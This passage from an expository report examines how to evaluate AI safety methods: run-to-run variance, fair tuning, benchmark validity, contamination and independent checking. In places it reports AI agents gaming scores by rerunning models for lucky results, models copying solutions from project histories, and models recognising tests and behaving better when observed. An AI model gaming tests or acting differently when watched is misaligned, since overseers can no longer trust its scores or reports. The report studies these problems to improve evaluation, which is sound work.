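With one run each, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, so two equally good methods would score at least 1 point apart almost half the time. Doubling the number of runs would halve the variance, while doubling the number of prompts would reduce it by less than 2 per cent.

If the laboratory trained five models with each method and the average gap was still 1 point, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.5 to 2.5 points. The laboratory would need about $2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2$, or 16, runs per method to have 80 per cent power to detect a true difference of 1 point, and more than 60 to detect a difference of half a point.

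### Where the variation comes from

The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. It usually determines the starting values of the model's parameters and the order of the training data. Developers also tune each method by trying settings such as the size of each training step, and different settings produce different models.

Testing adds more variation. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites a study in which this randomness changed the verdict on a model's safety for about a quarter of prompts, on average. (Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.)

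The wording of the prompts can mislead researchers even when they repeat the training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) describes fine-tuning several models, or training existing models further, to reason in Greek. All 12 of the fine-tuned versions they checked seemed to have become 3 points worse at commonsense questions. When they asked the same questions with a stricter answer format, they found a gain of 1.7 points instead. Testing another 12 training runs in the old format would not have exposed the problem.

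The grader, which is often another language model, can also be biased. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used one to check grammar, and it rejected correct answers from one of their models because a software bug had put a stray marker in front of them. Fixing the bug turned an apparent loss in grammar into a gain. In the example of methods A and B, model A might tend to repeat a dangerous request while refusing it, causing the grader to count 1 per cent of its harmless answers as harmful. That error alone would account for almost the whole gap between the methods.

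### How much do runs vary?

Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent several weeks trying to raise their models' accuracy, and built five more training sets to do it. They then trained one model three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent. This range of 7.7 points was larger than any of the differences they had been interpreting. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, so they would have needed about 11 runs per method to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, with a power of 90 per cent, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points.

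Three runs also give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between runs. The 95 per cent interval for the standard deviation between runs was 2.3 to 27.7 points. Some measures hardly varied, since all three models reasoned in Greek almost every time.

Other studies have found smaller differences between seeds, but these can still complicate comparisons. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents trained a small language model further, the standard deviation over three seeds was mostly between 1 and 3 points, though it reached 6.9 on coding. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three kinds of safety training. The share of unsafe answers differed by up to 2.3 points between seeds, and the share of harmless requests refused differed by up to 8 points.

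Large effects can still be clear despite variation between seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on sets of five models that differed only in their seed. In the most extreme case, a model scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed, but fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case. Training can also be quite stable. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models to write code by trial and error, the standard deviation was about half a point or less for a 32-billion-parameter model and up to 1 point for a 7-billion-parameter one. The 1 point assumed for methods A and B is therefore plausible but could be several times too low, so researchers have to measure the variation for their own method and test.

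### Progress that vanished

Several fields of machine learning have reported progress that shrank or disappeared under fair comparison. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Peter Henderson and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. They ran one algorithm ten times with the same settings but different random seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average results looked as if they came from different algorithms. Many papers at the time reported five runs or fewer.

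In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues ran several published algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. They found that scores from the usual handful of runs were too uncertain to support many of the conclusions people drew from them. They recommended reporting confidence intervals and an average that leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. That average is sensible for games, but a safety comparison should also report the worst run, because a developer needs to know if one run in three goes badly wrong, as in the Greek experiment.

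Unequal tuning can create the appearance of progress even when researchers do many runs. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2018), Mario Lucic and colleagues compared versions of a technique in which one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. With enough tuning and restarts, most versions reached similar scores, and none was consistently better than the version introduced in 2014. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim found a similar problem in research on networks trained to measure how similar two images are. Papers had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of ten-year-old methods, but the improvements were marginal at best when every method was given the same network and tuning procedure.

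Tuning a new method more than an old one can make the new method look better when it isn't. For example, suppose that every setting of both methods is equally good, and that scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point. If a developer tries 20 settings of the new method and reports the best, its score will be about 1.9 points higher, on average, than that of an old method tried only once.

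Practice has improved since then, but not everywhere. On a checklist reproduced in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), authors now report whether their paper gives error bars and which source of variation the bars cover. Yet *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning had improved mathematical reasoning far less than earlier papers claimed, and that scores depended on seeds, prompt formats and even hardware. Researchers who repeat their training often stop at two or three runs, which can reveal large variation but are too few to measure it well.

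Tests can also be far too small. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) presents a defence against harmful fine-tuning and states that each of its results comes from a single run. Two runs with identical settings differed by eight points on a measure of harm and by 20 percentage points in refusal rate. The difference in refusals amounted to two answers, because the test had only ten prompts. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about training language models on a small budget, Verma (2026) mentions a test that ranked models differently when it was expanded from 36 samples to 500.

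### A procedure for a fair comparison

These failures suggest the following procedure:

1. State the claim, including the two methods, the kind of model, the outcome and the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Tune the comparator with the same budget as the new method, counting attempts, computing and staff time.
3. Choose the prompts, the grader and the main measure before seeing any results.
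4. Train several models with each method, using a small pilot to estimate how many runs are necessary.
5. Calculate errors that take account of pairs and groups in the data.
6. Test the final models on held-out prompts, which nobody has used to develop or choose a method.
7. Measure side effects and costs, such as lost abilities, refusals of harmless requests and computing time.
8. Report every run and every method tried.

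Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains the calculations behind much of the fifth step. If both models answer the same prompts, we can compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose that 250 of the 10,000 prompts produce harmful answers from both models, 150 only from model A and 50 only from model B. The standard error of the difference is then about $\sqrt{150 + 50}/10{,}000$, or 0.14 points, roughly half the earlier figure. The one-point gap between the models is about seven standard errors.

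Pairing the answers strengthens the evidence about these two models but adds none about the methods used to train them. Miller's formulas account for chance in the choice of prompts and in the answers, so they do not cover variation between training runs. The simplest way to include that variation is to calculate one score for each run and compare the two methods' scores, as in the five-run interval above.

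Groups of related prompts, such as those built from one template, usually increase the standard error. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and the standard error tripled when Miller accounted for this grouping.

Miller also advises against making a model's answers less random just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under test. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt one time in ten, it will look safe on that prompt to testers who always take its most probable answer. It is better to collect several ordinary answers to each prompt and average the results.

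### When only one large run is affordable

A laboratory may be able to train its largest model only once. It can still test that model thoroughly, and variation between training runs hardly matters if it only wants to decide whether to release the model, since that is the one people will use. But it is hard to credit the result to a method after a single run, because the laboratory can't tell how much the result would have changed if it had trained the model again in the same way.

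A team can train several smaller models with each method to estimate how much runs vary. With a single large run per method, the gap must be about 2.8 times the standard deviation between runs to be significant at the 5 per cent level. For methods A and B, that is 2.8 points, so the observed gap of 1 point would be far too small. This assumes that large models vary as much as small ones. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the larger model varied less, but a model with about 36 billion parameters varied a lot when Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained it three times.

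Another option is to repeat only the last stage of training. Pretraining, when a model first learns from a huge amount of text, usually accounts for most of the cost, and a laboratory can fine-tune the same pretrained model many times. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* cites research on BERT, an older language model, in which changing the random seed for fine-tuning caused more disagreement between models than changing the seed for pretraining. If this is also true of current models, repeating the last stage would capture much of the variation.

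Before it starts the large run, the laboratory should also write down the result it expects based on the small models, so that it can't fit an explanation to the result afterwards.

### Automated researchers and human researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents can find training methods that make language models behave better. The study covered ten failures, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, saw its scores and tried again.

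For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety research had up to eight hours for each method they proposed. They submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average.

The evidence is good for the first of the two claims, that the agents' methods reduce the failures. Chen and colleagues fixed the tests in advance, and each agent had to describe its method before seeing the result. For each of the ten failures, the best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a held-out test. If the methods did nothing, the probability of ten successes out of ten would be about one in 1,000. The ten results came from separate training runs, so a single lucky seed can't explain them.

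Chen and colleagues then used the held-out tests to choose which methods to examine further, so those tests could no longer give an unbiased score for the chosen methods. For the final check, they used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and questions another over several turns. In that check, models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure.

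The agents' methods had to be checked on tests the agents had not trained for. In a separate trial, the agents could see their scores on only one test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. Their best method closed 71 per cent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score on that test, but only 2 per cent on a second test, and it made the model worse on a third.

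The evidence for the second claim, that the agents are better than human researchers, is much weaker. Two of the three authors worked on the study at Anthropic, which does not call it a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and saw a score for every one. The tuning was therefore unequal, as in the studies of image generation.

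The scoring made the lack of feedback a bigger disadvantage. A method scored zero overall unless it improved the results on every one of the three to five tests for a failure. An agent could see which test its method had not improved and fix the problem, but a person could not. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check on the model's general abilities.

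Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best of many scores also favours the agents. If 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average by luck alone. Each human idea, by contrast, was trained with three seeds. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had rerun the same model, hoping to get a higher score by luck, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

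Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20 per cent. The first figure averages the agents' best results over several runs, while the second averages all the methods that six people proposed. According to the same summary, the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

Chen and colleagues also compared the ideas themselves more fairly. They started 30 new runs from the human ideas and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two sets did about equally well. This suggests that much of the agents' advantage came from being able to try again. The comparison is still imperfect, because the agents could abandon a human idea that was not working.

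On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, scores fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods still passed the check on general abilities, because the test was so small that a drop usually had to exceed 11 to 13 points to count as significant. But ten falls out of ten are as unlikely by chance as ten successes out of ten, so anyone who accepts the held-out results as evidence that the methods made models safer should also accept that they probably made models worse at following instructions.

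The agents do well on cost. Five agents at about $4 an hour each cost at most $960 for 48 hours, while one human idea cost up to $1,200 at $150 an hour. Neither figure includes the cost of the computers used to train the models, and the agents used far more computer time.

The paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, meaning failures researchers already know how to test for. The version on Anthropic's blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The narrower wording is better because the study provides no evidence about failures that researchers can't yet test for. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that when agents do safety research, their remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch.

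A direct comparison would give human researchers and agents the same computing budget and let both see their scores and revise their methods. Each side would then choose one method, and somebody else would retrain both methods with new seeds and test them on prompts neither side had seen.

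## Does a better test score mean a safer model?

Suppose a laboratory has compared two training methods fairly, and the models trained with method B score better on a safety test. The laboratory can be confident that method B improves the score, but not yet that it makes models safer, because the score may not measure safety. Whether it does is a question of construct validity, which extra training runs or prompts will not answer.

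Most such tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The designer of a benchmark starts from an abstract property, such as harmlessness, then chooses tasks that should reveal it and a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how carefully researchers do this. For the study, 29 expert reviewers read 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences.

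About 78 per cent of the papers defined the property they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem, because researchers disagree about what words like "harmlessness" mean. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 per cent of the papers gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, while 53 per cent offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

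The review covered papers up to 2024 and left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. The reviewers also had to make difficult judgements, and when two of them read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A benchmark with a vague definition could still work well, so we also need to look at how models score on it.

### Safety or general ability?

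A safety benchmark may mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked for this in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.
2. They combined these into one capability score for each model, using the weighted sum on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation.
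3. They calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. A value of 1 means that both put the models in the same order, and −1 means that the orders are opposite.

They scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer. The results varied enormously.

| Benchmark | Aim | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
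| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, with the answer in the text | A check on the version below | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, with too little information | Avoiding stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

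The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at only 0.68 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA looked much like two more capability benchmarks. A company could train a larger model, get a higher TruthfulQA score and advertise this as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

A safety score that correlates highly with capability may still measure something about safety. A model that knows more medicine may give patients fewer dangerous answers, which does make them safer. But the higher score is then not evidence that a safety technique worked, because any method of making the model more capable might have raised it. To show that the technique helped, a laboratory has to compare models that are about equally capable.

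A low correlation proves little either, since a benchmark that scored models at random would also have a correlation near zero. The middling correlations are uncertain too. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.33 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.6, while 0.82 has one of roughly 0.6 to 0.9.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of tasks. Calibration, which Cooke's procedure scores in experts, is an example. A direct measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy, but the Brier score, another common measure, had one of 0.96. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better. For a perfectly calibrated model that always states a confidence of $p$ in a yes-or-no answer, it averages

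$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p) .$$

A model with 90 per cent confidence and 90 per cent accuracy scores 0.09, while one with 60 per cent for both scores 0.24, although its confidence matches its accuracy equally well.

In newer studies, safety scores rise with capability on some benchmarks and metrics but not on others. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined models are to misuse dangerous capabilities when they work as agents, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a public ranking of chat models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two metrics on R-Judge, a test that asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. When the score gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, its correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.71. When it counted only the safe records, the correlation was 0.16. In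 fictional scenarios that gave models an opportunity to blackmail someone or leak information, models with more knowledge tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44). Developers therefore have to check each benchmark and metric separately.

### Do safety benchmarks agree with each other?

If two benchmarks measure the same property, they should rank models in a similar order. They should agree less with benchmarks of other properties. Psychologists call these requirements convergent and discriminant validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies them to language models, and describes the latent factor model as the simplest way to express them mathematically. In its most basic form, a model's standardised score on benchmark $j$ is

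$$x_j = \lambda_j \theta + \varepsilon_j ,$$

where $\theta$ is the hidden property, $\lambda_j$ is the benchmark's correlation with it and $\varepsilon_j$ is error. If the errors are independent, two benchmarks have a correlation of $\lambda_1 \lambda_2$. So if two "bias" benchmarks have a correlation of 0.3, at least one of them has a correlation of no more than $\sqrt{0.3}$, or 0.55, with whatever they both measure.

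In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of which concerned safety. Scores on safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated only weakly with each other. A developer can't tell from the label alone whether some of these benchmarks are bad measures or whether their designers meant different things by the same word, in which case each could be a valid measure of what its designers meant.

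BBQ had the clearest problem. Its accuracy scores should reflect bias, but they ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks did than like other bias benchmarks did. This fits the earlier result for the BBQ questions that contain the answer. According to Desai and colleagues, companies releasing a new model often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias. They also found that benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, sometimes ranked models more similarly than benchmarks on the same subject did. A model that only gets better at multiple-choice questions might therefore appear to become safer.

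Wang and colleagues asked whether a developer choosing a model could use one agent-safety benchmark in place of another. They did not expect their four benchmarks to agree, because each concerns a different behaviour, and they found that the benchmarks were not interchangeable for the 18 models with scores on three of them. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best score (0.89 out of 1) on AgentHarm, which measures how little of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4 per cent of the harmless records as harmless. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect a lack of ability, because the benchmark does not separate refusing a task from trying and failing. But that can't be the whole explanation, because a model with even less scientific knowledge scored only 0.35.

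R-Judge's official score, F1, has a different flaw. It combines recall, the share of unsafe records that a model catches, with precision, the share of its warnings that are correct. If a share $\pi$ of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of $\pi$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi} .$$

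In R-Judge, $\pi$ is 0.527, so this useless program scores 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, even though all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

Wang and colleagues also show that such comparisons can produce false patterns when they include only a few models. Among their first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm (a correlation of −0.64), which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was close to zero (0.02).

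### When can attack success rates be compared?

Many safety scores are attack success rates, the share of attacks that get a model to produce something harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions drawn from these rates rest on comparing unlike things or on measurements with low validity.

For example, suppose a model gives a harmful answer on 1 per cent of attempts. A team that tries each prompt once will report a success rate of 1 per cent. If another team tries each prompt 100 times and counts it as a success when any attempt works, it will report about

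$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%,$$

assuming that the attempts are independent. Anyone who compared the two reports would think they were about very different models. Even with the same number of attempts, the teams may use different prompts or define harm differently. One grader might count any answer that isn't a refusal, while another counts only instructions that would actually work. A rate from the first grader could fall because a model refuses more politely worded nonsense, without any change in the useful help it gives to criminals.

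### Faulty tests

A benchmark can be designed to measure the right property and still score answers wrongly. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems. For each one, a model is given a real problem report from an open-source project, and hidden tests are run on the code the model writes. The benchmark measures capability, which matters for safety because companies decide which safeguards a model needs partly by how capable it is.

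OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after three experts had screened each problem. It later audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 had serious flaws. In 35.5 per cent, the hidden tests required details that the problem description did not mention. For example, the tests for one problem accepted only solutions that contained a function named `get_annotation`. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

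The figure of 59.4 per cent covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones its model often failed, where flawed tests are most likely. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark's 500, though there may be others among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit. If nobody could solve those 82 except by guessing or remembering the hidden requirements, the highest possible score without doing either would be 83.6 per cent. The best models had already reached 80.9 per cent, so further gains would have been weak evidence of programming skill.

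OpenAI advised other developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited that benchmark as well. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark, and engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation.

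The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. A model can pass a broken task because some tests accept incomplete work, though others reject correct work. Even if the models had gone from failing every broken task to passing them all, that would explain only 30 of the 57 points gained, so the faults don't show that the progress was an illusion.

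### Familiar questions and recognisable tests

A benchmark is contaminated if a model saw its tasks or answers in training. The model may then remember an answer that it could not have worked out. Suppose that a model solves 60 per cent of new problems but 95 per cent of those it has seen before. If it has seen 30 per cent of a benchmark, its score will be

$$0.3 \times 95\% + 0.7 \times 60\% = 70.5\% .$$

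OpenAI checked SWE-bench Verified for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered which version of the software had introduced that setting. This is good evidence that contamination occurred, but OpenAI did not estimate how much it raised any model's score.

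A model can also find the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Writing new problems would not prevent this if models could still access the solutions.

Safety benchmarks can fail in a similar way. A model trained to refuse prompts from a public list may refuse those prompts but still answer the same requests when they are reworded.

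A model may also recognise that it is being tested, even if the questions are new. While working on the problem with the hidden setting, GPT-5.2 wrote, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." This is harmless in a programming exercise, but in a safety test, a model that recognised the situation might behave better than it does with real users.

Suppose that model A gives harmful answers to 2 per cent of risky requests in real use, and model B to 4 per cent. Both behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test. If model A recognises half of the test prompts and model B recognises 90 per cent, their measured rates will be

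$$0.5 \times 2\% = 1\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.1 \times 4\% = 0.4\% .$$

The more dangerous model gets the better score. Testing with more prompts, which Kaur's calculations about rare failures support, would make the scores more precise but leave the ranking wrong.

Knowing what share of tests a model recognises is not enough to correct its score, because the model could recognise every test and still behave as it does in real use. Researchers could measure how recognising a test changes its behaviour by writing each request in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one that closely resembles real use, and sending them at random. If the model behaves worse when the signs are missing, its ordinary test score is too favourable. A small difference would not prove that the score is accurate, because the model might recognise both versions as tests.

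Test conditions can also differ from real use because real attackers change their methods. Defences that did well against fixed attacks have often failed against attackers who adapted to them.

### Has anyone else checked?

OpenAI found the flaws in SWE-bench Verified when it rechecked the benchmark, which it had helped to build. Few teams have such a strong reason to look for faults in their own work, so a safety claim is more credible if someone else has tried to refute it.

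Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, reports a pilot study of how often this happens. None of the ten alignment papers he examined cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. His 95 per cent interval for the share of papers that do so runs from 0 to 27.8 per cent. With no cases among $n$ papers, the upper limit of this kind of interval is

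$$\frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2} = \frac{3.84}{13.84} \approx 27.8\% .$$

The sample was small, and Navaie coded all the papers himself. The result suggests that independent checks are uncommon, but it is compatible with one in four papers citing such a check. Citations probably understate the number of checks, because other teams usually attempt a replication only after the original paper is published. A better study would search the later literature too. Navaie has registered a plan for a larger study with at least 30 papers and two coders, but it uses the same kind of marker.

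The papers did better in other ways. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations seriously, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results.

Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for research of this kind:

1. Publish plans, code and data, or explain what is withheld and why.
2. Report all results, including failures, and disclose conflicts of interest.
3. Make claims only as strong as the evidence.
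4. Have an independent team try to reproduce or refute major claims.
5. Keep data, code and models available in stable, documented versions.
6. Make red teaming a normal part of safety research.
7. Keep a record of assumptions, unknowns and remaining risks.
8. State what a result does and does not imply for decisions.

Higher-stakes work has to meet more demands. Exploratory work needs little more than clear labels and a short list of uncertainties, while a claim that a company uses to justify releasing a model has to meet all eight principles. Researchers can show dangerous material to vetted outsiders instead of publishing it.

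The fourth principle would address the gap in the pilot most directly, but the code is still a draft in some respects. One table calls the eighth principle "epistemic hygiene", which includes separating speculation from fact, while the scoring guide calls it "decision relevance". Navaie also says that in a trial on eight well-known papers, independent verification scored near zero in every field. That is wrong for three of the four fields, where his own table gives averages of 0.75 to 1 out of 2. These averages don't show that outsiders had verified anything, though, because a paper can score 1 for strong internal checks alone.

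Navaie acknowledges that the code cannot certify a system as safe, that it takes time and money, and that researchers might claim to follow it without changing how they work. Two coders agreed fairly well in the trial, but they overlapped on only three papers. Nobody yet knows whether papers that follow the code are right more often. Navaie proposes testing the code, itself a technique, by comparing research done under it with a control group.

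### What would make a score informative?

A laboratory should first state which harm a test concerns and how a better score would reduce it. For example, a new model that refuses more requests to write scam messages would reduce fraud if real fraudsters phrase their requests like the test prompts, can't easily get the same help elsewhere, and don't simply rephrase a refused request. Without such an explanation, the refusal rate is a surrogate measure with an unknown link to harm, like the number of hazards an analyst finds.

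Researchers can check each step in the explanation. They could score several versions of a model before release, then examine a sample of real conversations, with privacy protections, to see whether the versions with better scores gave fraudsters less usable help. Before any release, they could also train some models to help with scams in ways that the test's designers don't know about, and see how many pass. As with red teaming, a pass is strong evidence only if dangerous models pass much less often than acceptable ones.

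The test also needs fresh items, written after the model's training has ended and kept private until the test is over. Giving the model both old and new items of similar difficulty would help to reveal contamination. If it refuses 99 per cent of the old scam requests and 80 per cent of the new ones, the second figure is the better guide to how often it will refuse real fraudsters.

Finally, a team with no stake in the result should repeat the test with its own prompts and grader. Rerunning the laboratory's files would catch arithmetic mistakes, but it would repeat any errors caused by a biased grader or unrealistic prompts. The outside team should also be free to change its attacks after seeing how the model responds, and to publish its findings even if the laboratory objects.

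## How should a decision be made on mixed evidence?

A railway company that has to choose its tools this year can't wait for a five-year trial. Suppose it is considering a program that searches signalling software for faults. It has a favourable case report, some enthusiastic engineers and a small experiment that found no significant benefit. How good the evidence has to be depends on how the company wants to use the program.

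Let $G$ be the gain from a decision if the program works, and $L$ the loss if it doesn't. The decision pays off on average if

$$\frac{P(\text{works})}{P(\text{does not work})} > \frac{L}{G} .$$

The figures below are invented, and the losses include the expected cost of accidents.

| Decision | Gain if it works | Loss if it doesn't | Odds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try the program on one project, alongside the usual manual reviews | £450,000 | £50,000 | 1 to 9 |
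| Require every supplier to use it | £20 million | £40 million | 2 to 1 |
| Stop the manual reviews and rely on it | £1 million | £20 million | 20 to 1 |

The company should try the program even if it thinks the program probably doesn't work. A trial costs little, the company can stop it at any time, and the results will help with later decisions.

Requiring the program calls for better evidence, because a rule also binds suppliers whom the program doesn't suit and may take years to withdraw. Once everyone uses the program, its users can no longer be compared with non-users. In the 1970s, a British committee on workplace safety concluded that rules prescribing specific precautions encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date before or soon after they took effect (recounted in Graydon and Holloway, 2016, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence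 in Assurance Arguments*).

Relying on the program requires the strongest evidence, because nobody can undo a collision. If the expected loss were £1 billion instead of £20 million, the company would need odds of 1,000 to 1. The standard can differ between two failures of the same system. In an example from the National Research Council, a railway signal may wrongly show "stop" once in 10,000 hours, because this only delays trains, but may wrongly show "go" only once in 100 million hours.

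### Evidence-based software engineering

Medicine has a procedure for decisions of this kind. Around 1990, studies found that doctors' failure to bring research together in systematic reviews could cost lives, and that experts' clinical judgement compared badly with such reviews. (A systematic review searches for all the studies on a question by a stated method and then combines them.) Kitchenham, Dybå and Jørgensen (2004), in *Evidence-based Software Engineering*, adapted the five steps that medical researchers had set out for doctors:

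1. Turn the problem into a question that research can answer.
2. Search for the best evidence.
3. Judge whether the evidence is valid, how large the effect is and whether it applies to your own situation.
4. Combine the evidence with practical experience and with the values and circumstances of the people affected.
5. Check how well the decision turned out and how well you carried out the other steps.

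The railway company might ask whether professional engineers who use the program find more serious faults in signalling software than those who review it by hand. But published studies may not answer a question this precise. In *Evidence-Based Software Engineering for Practitioners* (2005), Dybå, Kitchenham and Jørgensen searched the abstracts of nearly two million articles for studies of professionals doing pair programming, in which two people write code together. They found four articles, none of which studied professionals.

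When there are several studies, comparing them can expose a bad one. A famous 1994 report by the Standish Group, a consultancy, put the average budget overrun of software projects at 189 per cent. Jørgensen and a colleague reviewed three other studies from the period, which found an average overrun of about 33 per cent. The Standish report did not explain how its projects were chosen, and its wording suggested that most of them were failures.

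The analogy with medicine fails in several ways. Programmers may use a technique well or badly, and they usually know which technique they are using, whereas a patient needs no skill to swallow a pill and need not know which pill it is. Kitchenham and colleagues note that evidence-based surgery, which also depends on skill, was far less advanced than the rest of evidence-based medicine. A design technique is also only one of many influences on a long project, so its effect on the finished product is hard to isolate. Finally, managers usually choose techniques for a whole project or department, whereas a doctor can choose a treatment for one patient.

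Medicine also has institutions that software engineering lacked. The Cochrane Collaboration, an international network, publishes and updates reviews of treatments and keeps a register of planned trials, so that unfavourable results don't disappear. Software companies have little reason to tell their competitors which techniques disappointed them.

Researchers took up systematic reviews, including the reviews of statistical power and effect size in software experiments. Practitioners seem to have changed less. In 2004, Kitchenham and colleagues thought that industry made little use of research results, partly because researchers presented them in ways managers could hardly understand. More than ten years later, the developers surveyed at Microsoft still based their opinions mostly on personal experience. Dybå and colleagues admitted that they had no evidence that their five steps led to better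 decisions, and knew of no practitioners who used them. The steps are still sensible, though untested, because each guards against a known mistake.

The fifth step is especially useful when the evidence is mixed, as long as nobody judges too early. In the 1980s, Kitchenham tested COCOMO, a formula for predicting how much effort a project will take. It fitted her first two projects almost perfectly but didn't fit any of the later ones even roughly. The railway company should therefore decide before its trial how many projects it will look at, and should not stop after one good or bad result.

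### Joining different kinds of evidence to one claim

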